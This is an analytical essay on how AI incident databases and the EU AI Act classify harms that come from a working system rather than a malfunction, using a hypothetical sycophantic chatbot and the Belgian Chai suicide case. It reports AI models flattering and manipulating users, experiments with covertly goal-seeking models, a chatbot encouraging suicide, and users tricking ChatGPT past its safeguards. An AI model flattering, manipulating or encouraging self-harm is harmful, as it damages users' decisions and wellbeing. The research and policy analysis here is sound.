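# Harms that fall between categories in AI incident taxonomies and regulation

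## Harm without malfunction, and who answers for it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. Researchers collect these events in public databases and classify them with taxonomies, and lawmakers, notably in the European Union, have written rules about which harms companies must prevent or report. The easiest incidents to classify are malfunctions, such as a self-driving car failing to recognise a pedestrian. Incidents are hard to classify under almost any scheme when the system worked as its makers intended and the harm resulted from someone's judgment.

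Suppose a 54-year-old school bookkeeper asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should cash in her pension and open a pottery studio. They discuss it most evenings for six weeks. The chatbot calls the plan brave, treats her doubts as nerves and compares her to founders who ignored cautious friends. It says nothing false, calculates correctly from the rent and expected takings she enters, and mentions once that many small businesses fail. She signs a five-year lease. Fourteen months later the studio closes, and she loses the money that she and her husband, who never used the chatbot, had meant to retire on. The developer had specified a warm, encouraging assistant that leaves decisions to the user, and none of the chatbot's replies was an error by that standard.

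The bookkeeper is invented, but the model's behaviour in the example is common. It is called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic system made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict. This shows that flattery can distort people's judgment about quarrels, but not that it would lead someone to take on a lease.

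In the bookkeeper's case, the chatbot operated as intended and no outsider used it for a criminal purpose, which makes the case harder to classify. It would have been a system failure, meaning an error, malfunction, loss of performance or biased output, if the chatbot had added up the rent wrongly. If a swindler had set up the chatbot to sell her a worthless franchise, the harm would have come from misuse by a third party, and the swindler would have been the culprit.

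CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has published an overview that sorts AI harms by the route they take, and the studio fits none of its routes comfortably. Intentional harm covers systems that people build to injure or that criminals misuse. Unintentional harm covers systems that behave unexpectedly or have consequences their developers did not foresee. One could squeeze the bookkeeper in there, since presumably nobody foresaw her in particular. But CSET traces such failures mostly to biases, or to differences between the conditions in which developers built a system and those in which people use it, and recommends more robust systems and restrictions on use. A more robust version of this chatbot would have encouraged her more reliably. (CSET also has a term, integration harm, for unintended harm from a working system that nobody misused or attacked.)

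### Manipulation and its neighbours

If the chatbot wronged the bookkeeper, the natural word for it is manipulation, which means changing a person's decision by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, often covertly. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most cited account of manipulation online, begins with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring more customers, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because she appeals openly to their capacity to weigh reasons and they can still refuse. If she threatens their jobs, or points a gun at them, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option, and they know exactly what is happening to them. If the gun is a convincing fake, she is deceiving them, because she causes them to believe something false.

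Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator influences people's decisions by changing what they believe, want or feel, either without their awareness or in ways that undermine assumptions they can normally rely on. Deception is usually a way of doing this, but people can also manipulate with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to keep you from flying.

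The bookkeeper knew that she was talking to a program and could see that it was encouraging her, so it is not obvious that anything was hidden from her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that hiddenness is hard to pin down for this reason, as almost every influence has some part that its target does not see. Susser and colleagues answer with the example of graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers who see one can work out roughly why it is there. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoke, they would feel manipulated, because the influence had exploited a reasonable assumption. The bookkeeper assumed that praise for her plan had something to do with its quality. If the chatbot would have praised nearly any plan, that assumption was false and she had no easy way of finding out.

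Not everyone accepts that manipulation must be covert, since nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips happen in plain view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) covers the covert account alongside rival accounts of manipulation as trickery or as pressure short of coercion. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) keep covertness as a useful proxy but warn that it fails in cases like the guilt trip. Susser and colleagues maintain that manipulation is covert. In their view, someone who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in anyway has either faced irresistible pressure or acted on a bad reason, and the decision remains that person's own.

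### Whose intent?

Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend the influence to be hidden, a condition that is very hard to meet when the influence comes from a model. Carroll and colleagues address such cases, in which a system may manipulate people even though its designers never meant it to. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Chatbots plainly can have incentives, because developers commonly fine-tune them to produce the kinds of replies that people rate highly. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without other constraints, a model trained this way likely has an incentive to win approval by any means, which presumably includes flattery. Having an incentive does not prove that the model acts on it. Covertness is the degree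 to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On one definition of harm they discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying that definition to the bookkeeper requires guessing what she would otherwise have done with her pension.

Intent is the hardest to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They also report a more exact test by Hal Ashton, which draws on criminal law. Under his test, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The chatbot had alternatives, since it could have produced a cooler reply. It could observe the lease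 only if the bookkeeper mentioned it. Whether it foresaw the lease depends on its internal model of the world, which is implicit in a language model and which researchers cannot read directly. It is also hard to say how the chatbot benefited from her signing the lease, as opposed to her enjoying the conversation.

One way out is to drop the intent requirement. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation by language agents without it, and the philosopher Marcia Baron has argued that even a human manipulator need only aim at getting their way and be reckless about how. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, a definition without intent is too broad, since it includes a system that makes a manipulative move once by accident. Michael Klenk's account in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) looks more promising for chatbots. It counts an influence as manipulative if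 it aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. One can look for that kind of indifference in a training objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from the designers, the purpose of the product, the user or the foreseeable effects, the last much as in negligence law. This seems the most workable answer for a regulator, who could then examine what the developer ought to have expected instead of the inside of the model.

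### What a warning label can do

The simplest disclosure, a notice that the source is an AI, does very little to protect people from manipulation they cannot see. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human as author made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it. Labels also made little difference in live conversation. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one, and 97.8% of the labelled group remembered the label afterwards.

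A warning about flattery itself would have been more relevant to the bookkeeper. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts from their lives with a chatbot. Some first read a notice that it might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who did trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but the warning did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make up. This complicates the hidden-influence account, because these people had some notice of the influence and it still worked on them. Either a general warning does not expose what matters, or flattery, like nagging, can work in the open.

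More specific disclosure works better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that named manipulative tactics turn by turn, highlighted the words that carried them and explained the hidden incentive they might serve. Of 488 people who sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective, those who used the interface shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than the control group. The pottery studio's case differs because the model in this experiment had a definite objective to expose, while the bookkeeper's chatbot had only a general lean towards approval. The chatbot's developer would also have had to warn users about its own product.

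### The person's own act

Her own signature came between the chatbot's last reply and the loss. CSET counts something as an AI harm only if there is a clear link from the system's behaviour to the damage. A recruitment tool that discriminates by name meets this test, but a phone with an AI assistant does not if a child runs up a bill by dialling a random number. The studio case falls between these examples. Courts face a similar difficulty when they ask whether a voluntary act breaks the chain of causation.

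Philosophers disagree about what the signature means. Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that manipulation does not take away the victim's choice and typically presupposes that the victim will choose. Massimo Renzo agrees that victims can still choose, and argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses the victim's own reasoning for someone else's ends. If Renzo is right, a rule that ends the inquiry once the victim is shown to have decided freely will miss manipulation altogether, because manipulated victims always make such a decision.

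Whichever of them is right, it is also hard to prove what caused the harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm, the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal, with or without instructions to use manipulative cues, while a control group read information cards. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A chat log full of flattery would therefore document the process, but it would not establish whether the bookkeeper went to the landlord's office because of the flattery or because of a wish she had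 held for twenty years.

Susser and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. Saying that someone "was manipulated" implies that the attempt succeeded, which outsiders can seldom establish. They propose judging manipulative practices instead, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could act on that standard, but a court deciding whether to compensate a particular woman would probably still want to know what led her to act.

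### Four questions

Four questions help show where a harm like this one is missed: whether it is on record, whether a category fits it, whether anyone must prevent or report it, and whether anyone must answer for it afterwards. A harm is wholly or partly unowned if the answer to any of them is no.

The bookkeeper's loss is almost certainly not on record, because from outside it looks like any other small business failure, and she may never connect it with the chatbot. It does not fit the categories of failure or misuse. It is doubtful that anyone had a duty to prevent it, although the EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques might cover an extreme version. Nobody is likely to report it, because nobody noticed it. Somebody might have to answer for it if she sued or complained to a consumer regulator, but she would face the difficulties about intent and causation, and her husband,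 who had no dealings with the developer, would probably face more.

One reasonable objection to calling any of this a gap in AI regulation is that existing law already covers it. Fraud law punishes people who deceive for gain, tort law makes careless people pay for the injuries they cause, and consumer law forbids misleading selling, whatever tool is used. If a human life coach had flattered the bookkeeper out of her pension, nobody would propose a separate incident taxonomy for life coaching. Carroll and colleagues find rules against manipulation in contract, tort, competition, consumer and employment law, among others, though they do not argue that existing law is enough. The philosopher Sophie Gibert holds a related view, that manipulation is never wrong in itself and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, one should identify that right and enforce it.

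Carroll and colleagues relay several doubts about whether people can enforce these laws against a machine's influence. Sunstein thinks a consistent legal account of manipulation is difficult because the rules are scattered over so many fields. Lauren Willis notes that most American law on deceptive trade practices does not formally require intent, yet courts treat it as key evidence, and there is little precedent on what intent means for an algorithm. She adds that the usual test of how a reasonable person would respond doesn't work when a company tailors a message to one individual at one moment, and that the company may be unable to recover what each customer saw. A saved chat log would ease that last problem. Lawmakers can also drop the intent requirement, as Britain has done for financial market manipulation, though the United States has kept it.

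Even at its strongest, the objection mostly concerns the fourth question. Its defenders can reply that liability also prevents harm, because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. That holds only if enough claims succeed, and a claim begins with someone noticing an injury and tracing it to a cause. If a thousand people each lost money after six weeks of encouragement, each would have a weak case and no obvious way of learning about the others. Their cases could be counted without proving anyone at fault, but only if there were a category for them.

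## How AI incident databases classify harm

A database has to accept the bookkeeper's loss as an incident before anyone can categorise it. The three public databases that matter most here are the AI Incident Database, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative; the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries; and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). None requires a malfunction, but their rules differ in ways that affect whether they count manipulation as an incident.

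### What counts as an incident

Of the definitions that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares, the AI Incident Database's is the loosest. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system had a part. Because an allegation is enough, editors don't have to settle what caused a loss before they record it. If the bookkeeper blamed the chatbot in a newspaper interview, her case would probably qualify. AIAAIC also accepts potential harm, but it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The six weeks of encouragement would not meet this definition because they were not sudden, but the closure of the studio might if people outside the town heard about it.

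The OECD's definition is the most detailed. According to Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
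- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so harm from ordinary use counts even without a malfunction. The OECD classifies near misses separately as AI hazards.

That list does not mention psychological harm, but Perset and Aranda place it under health in a clarifying note, and they place financial loss under property. The bookkeeper's lost pension would therefore count, and so would a breakdown that followed. In an annex, they treat psychological harm as a separate type and note that it can be harder to assess and quantify than physical harm. The definition does not separately cover distorting someone's judgment, which would count only if it led to a harm the definition does cover. Lawmakers have written narrower definitions for mandatory reports, such as the EU AI Act's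 "serious incident" and California's "critical safety incident".

### Which incidents reach the databases

A broad definition helps only if someone notices the harm and writes about it. The AI Incident Database relies on published reports, mostly news stories. Anyone can submit one, and the collaborative looks for more. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) notes that more than 99% of those reports were in English as of March 2023. The OECD monitor also finds its incidents in the news. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) warns that a collection built on journalism overrepresents events that grab attention or fit a current debate. Less newsworthy harms, such as the failure of a pottery studio, are likely to be missed.

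Developers have better evidence than journalists because they may have records of the conversations, but they cannot tell from a friendly conversation what the user did next. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which come to light only if the people affected report them. Covert manipulation is therefore unlikely to be reported, since its targets may never notice it.

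The OECD has designed a form that would let people report incidents directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the form, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field is the type of harm, which lists psychological harm as a separate option. Another is the relationship between the AI system and the incident. This field again refers to malfunction, defining a "direct cause" as a system that was the primary reason for the incident because of a malfunction or erroneous output. The framework mentions systems that function as intended only under malicious use, human error or a breach of the law.

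The bookkeeper could tick "contributing factor", but the framework reserves that for systems with a supportive or secondary role. She could tick "overreliance", which it describes as a user depending too much on the AI and disregarding proper oversight, but she would then be reporting her own conduct as the problem. She could also choose several links, or choose "other" and explain in her own words, though free-text answers are hard to count. The definition behind the form does not require malfunction, but the form still makes it hard to report that a working system was the main cause.

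### Three classification schemes

The AI Incident Database labels its records using several taxonomies. GMF covers why a system failed, CSET's covers what harm it did, and MIT's covers some of both.

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor designed the GMF (goals, methods and failures) taxonomy for cases in which outsiders have to infer the technical cause. An annotator starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the news report. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to work out the system's likely methods, and from all of this infers a technical cause of the failure. Annotators also mark each label as "known" or "potential".

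In Pittaras and McGregor's worked example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Under their scheme, the goal was translation, the method was a neural network, and the failure causes were limited training data and distributional bias, a skew in the data the system learned from. Pittaras and McGregor tried the scheme on roughly the first 12% of the database and found that about half the labels were known and half were potential.

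GMF lets annotators add new causes to its list, and it counts faults in a system's specification as technical failures. An annotator could argue that a chatbot trained to win approval has a faulty specification, but this requires a judgment about what the developer should have wanted. If the developer wanted a warm and encouraging assistant and got one, the annotator has to either find fault with that aim or leave the field empty.

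CSET's scheme, as Hoffmann and Frase describe it, requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity that experienced harm, an event in which harm happened or an issue that could reasonably lead to it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm or issue and that system's behaviour. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase count a 2018 accident in Arizona as an AI harm because an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its model struggled to classify a jaywalker. They exclude a driverless train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, since staff had not set the brakes after maintenance and the AI had nothing to do with the crash. They add that AI harm can also occur when a system functions as expected and people operate it as intended.

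CSET's scheme separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually has to be inferred. Injury, financial loss and property damage are tangible, while psychological harm is intangible. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident they reviewed, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, and others would say that the fans or the referee had suffered emotional distress.

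Partly for this reason, the AI Incident Database's version of the scheme records only three intangible harms: harmful content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase mention that psychological harm might be added later. Under this version, an annotator could record the bookkeeper's lost pension as financial loss if the direct link held, but would have no field for what happened to her judgment.

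MIT's scheme comes from a repository of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and software applied it to the incidents. As the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page explains, one part sorts incidents by cause, recording whether a human or an AI was mainly responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other part has seven risk domains:

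- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Manipulation falls under several of these domains, depending on who is behind it. The subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which has 193 incidents, covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over others. An AI that manipulates people in pursuit of its own goals belongs under system safety. A product that flatters its users, when nobody is using it to defraud them and the AI isn't pursuing its own goals, fits best under "overreliance and unsafe use", a part of human-computer interaction. MIT defines that subdomain mainly by what users do, such as treating the system as human, trusting it or relying on it.

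Few incidents have been classified under human-computer interaction or socioeconomic harm. The software classified 988 incidents, and the other five domains account for 948 of them. If each incident has one domain, at most 40 remain for these two. It is hard to tell how much of this is because such harm is rare and how much is because of what journalists cover.

### One death under three schemes

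A Belgian case shows how the schemes work on a real record. In March 2023, news outlets reported that a man had died by suicide after talking to Eliza, a chatbot from the company Chai. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* records that the chatbot had encouraged him to do so for the sake of the planet. According to the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), he had talked with the chatbot intensely for six weeks, and his widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. The chatbot was behaving only partly as designed, since such a product is meant to hold long, absorbing conversations, but presumably nobody at Chai wanted it to encourage suicide.

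The death clearly qualifies as an incident. The OECD record attributes it to the use of the system and does not mention a malfunction. The record's text is AI-generated, and it describes the chatbot as running on a model called GPT-J in one place and as based on ChatGPT in another.

Under GMF, the goal is conversation and the method is a language model, whichever one it was. The failure cause is harder to classify. An annotator could name a missing safeguard against messages about suicide, which would fairly describe the worst messages but leave out the weeks of conversation that presumably gave them their force. If Chai had added a filter that blocked any mention of suicide, the technical failure would have disappeared, but the man might still have spent six weeks growing more frightened while talking to a chatbot that agreed with him.

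The AI Incident Database lists the GMF and MIT taxonomies as applied to this record, but not CSET's. The man, his death and the AI system clearly satisfy three of CSET's four elements. The fourth, a direct link, depends on whether he would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. His widow thinks he would have, but his fears about the climate might have led to his death anyway, and no annotator can settle that from news reports. If the link holds, the death is a tangible harm to physical health, in the same category as the pedestrian's in Arizona. The database also names his family and friends among those harmed, but CSET's taxonomy has no category for their grief.

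MIT's scheme does have a category for the relationship between the man and the chatbot. The Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's record, *インシデント 505*, shows that the software assigned the case to "overreliance and unsafe use". That label is reasonable, and probably the best of the three results, but it covers only his reliance on the chatbot and not the encouragement. MIT's subdomain for toxic content, which includes advice and encouragement to act, would have covered the encouragement but not the reliance. The subdomain with "manipulation" in its name would have required a person seeking an advantage over him.

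### Integration harm

Hoffmann started instead with the incidents and examined how each harm came about. She looked for repeated patterns in the chain of events across more than 200 cases that CSET had already annotated, and identified six mechanisms of harm.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
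| AI misuse | Users turn a system to harmful ends against its developer's intentions | Forum users produced hateful speech in celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attackers compromise a system or get round its safeguards | Users tricked ChatGPT into giving instructions for crimes |
| AI failures | A system errs, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
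| Failures of human oversight | People who supervise a system do not catch or overrule its errors | Reviewers upheld over half the cheating flags from software that had flagged 97% of English tests |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in the place where people deploy it | Starbucks scheduling software gave staff erratic hours at short notice |

CSET had not chosen its annotated cases at random, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. By her coding, the other 111 involved no AI failure, which is a good reason not to build a general taxonomy around failure. Many of those 111 involved deliberate harm. In 48 incidents, she could tell that the harm was intentional but not whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful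 one.

The category that matters most for the bookkeeper is integration harm, which is a side effect of putting a working system in a particular setting. Chicago police deployed ShotSpotter, a system that detects the sound of gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls. Another example is closer to manipulation. An audit of Amazon found that its search engine ranked products containing vaccine misinformation above accurate ones, and that people who had looked at such products were then more likely to see others recommended. The algorithms were promoting popular and relevant products, as they normally do, and the harm came through what customers might believe as a result.

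The bookkeeper's case fits here better than anywhere else, but not perfectly. Hoffmann describes the trigger as the deployment of a functional system in a mismatched context. A general-purpose chatbot has no particular context to mismatch, since its developer offered it for conversation about more or less anything, and the bookkeeper used it for that. Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment in which the deployer consults the people affected before adopting a system. This suits a coffee chain with a known workforce, but it is less clear whom a chatbot company should consult about a topic such as pottery studios.

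Intent is also hard to classify. Hoffmann acknowledges that it is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between accidental and deliberate harm. Because outsiders rarely know what a company discussed before release, she treated harms as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. This is a sensible rule for a researcher, but it means that if a company released a product knowing that its flattery kept people talking, the harm would count as integration harm until evidence of that knowledge became public.

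### Harm without an incident

Incident databases have no good way to record harms that rarely occur as individual events. Hoffmann sets aside several such harms that she considers worth studying, including AI's energy consumption, the effect on education of overreliance on AI, and the adverse effects of AI companions on human relationships. Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every evening and over three years stops calling his friends. The harm didn't happen on a particular day, and a reporter would have no obvious moment to write about it. His friends might not connect his silence with the chatbot, and he might say he was happier.

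MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* partly fills the gap. It rates the severity of harm in each record of the AI Incident Database, from negligible to catastrophic. It began with ten categories based on CSET's taxonomy and added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An incident can have ratings in several categories, so the Belgian man's death could count as both physical and psychological harm. A language model assigns the ratings, and MIT reports that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other.

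The new categories do not capture the case of the man who lost touch with his friends. MIT states that the tracker misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers, because it rates individual incidents. Its lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a negligible rating for psychological harm may mean that the harm was slight or that no journalist asked about it.

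### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

Children are a useful test case because much of the concern about them involves attachment, persuasion and habit. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a minor or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, so the results depend heavily on one source.

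Where the reports allowed it, Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one code for harm to an individual and one for harm to the wider population. They also gave each incident one primary "failure mode", meaning the failure closest to the harm. Two members of the team coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. Before the disagreements were settled, the team measured agreement on 150 random incidents with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions, and the team calls its findings about failure modes provisional.

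Most of the harm fell into two groups. Harms to representation, dignity and social identity accounted for 475 incidents, nearly all involving sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Psychological harm accounted for 409, including 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Coders chose technical failure of the model as the primary failure mode in 196 incidents (15%), and a failure in how people had designed, deployed or governed the system in 779 (59%). That gap is wide enough to hold despite considerable disagreement between coders, especially as they disagreed most over closely related codes, such as breaking contextual norms and breaking regulations.

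Jiao and colleagues included a report only if it had enough detail to code a failure mode, a safety engineering term for the way in which a system departs from its intended function. They do not treat this requirement as a flaw, and the limitation they name is that a single code leaves out contributing failures. But a companion chatbot that a lonely teenager cannot stop using may still be performing its intended function. Their scheme covers such cases with a code for "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", which they used as the primary failure mode in 146 incidents. The code is useful, but it stretches the word "failure" to include a design that worked as intended but that the coders think should have been different.

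The choice of harm code affects which cases a reader can later find. The coders recorded the death of a fourteen-year-old Character.AI user as loss of life and described the psychological process that led to it only in the failure-mode field, on which coders agreed less. Anyone who searched the harm codes for psychological damage would miss the case. Jiao and colleagues also expect that their counts understate slow harms, such as dependency and subtle persuasion. Every incident reached them through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

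### Wider definitions or more labels

Hoffmann and Frase give grounds for caution about widening the definitions of harm to clearly include manipulation and slow harm. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both show a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differ substantially, probably because they define and collect harm differently. Analysts who use different databases may therefore reach recommendations that cannot be compared. Widening the definition in one database would make this problem worse, especially for the harms observers disagree about most. If recorded psychological incidents doubled in a year, a regulator would not know whether chatbots had become more harmful or editors had begun counting more cases as harm.

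Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies. Conflicting definitions cause friction because a legal definition determines what companies must report, and governments eventually have to reconcile theirs. Taxonomies can coexist because they can cover different aspects of the same event, such as its causes and its harms. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently.

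CSET's annotations show how a database can preserve comparability by applying a definition of harm after incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give each count twice, once for all annotated incidents and once for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The information and communication sector, for instance, has 82 annotated incidents, of which 59 meet the definition. Researchers can use the lower figure, or examine the other 23 records if they think CSET's test is too strict. Those records would not be available to check if the database had applied the test at the point of entry.

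It therefore seems better for a public research database, whose records impose no duty on anyone, to admit incidents broadly and classify them with several sets of labels. However, Sidhu and colleagues note that no taxonomy yet covers the whole database, and each new one gives annotators more work. Software can do some of this work, as it has for MIT's scheme, but it can only classify what the reports contain.

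Existing taxonomies could cover manipulation by adding an explicit option for "no failure identified", so that annotators don't have to invent one, and a field for harm that came about through a person's own decision, so that such cases can be found. Counting them would still be difficult. Sidhu and colleagues list counting harm that one model spreads across many people as an open problem. The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to form a single incident, and Perset and Aranda say that small incidents can add up to a serious one. A thousand ruined pensions could therefore enter the OECD's monitor as one serious incident, but someone would first have to find the thousand people affected.

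## How the EU AI Act treats manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has narrower definitions than a research database and attaches duties and fines to them. The Act bans some manipulation, whether or not the system malfunctioned. But the ban applies only above a threshold of significant harm, and only the makers of certain listed systems, which include few chatbots, must report serious harm.

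### Tiers and dates

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes these tiers and reviews whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The dates below reflect a 2026 amendment.

| Tier | What falls in it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Practices that Article 5 bans, including harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
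| High risk | Uses listed in Annex III, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | From 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes and other systems that Article 50 covers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | No specific duties |

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. What matters is the purpose that the provider intends. (The provider is the body that develops a system and places it on the market. A body that uses the system professionally is a deployer.)

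The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III. It entered into force six days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Its recitals explain that technical standards were late and that national governments were slow to set up the bodies that would apply them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes it as the first substantive amendment to the Act. The amendment also added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate sexually explicit material of people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both were to apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published that August.

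### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) bans selling or using an AI system only if it meets all four of the article's conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

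Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, goes through the guidelines condition by condition.

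The ban covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to notice and spoken messages hidden under other sounds. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. Deceptive techniques undermine a person's free choice in ways the person does not notice or cannot resist. The ban can apply even when people know what is being done to them, if they cannot resist it. The EU has therefore not adopted Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation must be hidden, and a guilt trip could count. If a provider has told users that its chatbot may make things up, the resulting misinformation is not a banned practice.

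The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the problem of intent, since a chatbot may be manipulative without anyone having meant it to be. The guidelines mostly avoid this problem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they accept that a system can manipulate people even if its provider or deployer intends no harm, and they excuse the company only if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise requires no intention to cause significant harm. It adds that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control.

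This standard is close to negligence, and it suits chatbots fairly well. A company that trains a model on users' approval may not intend it to flatter them into bad decisions. But researchers have published a good deal on sycophancy, so a large developer would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

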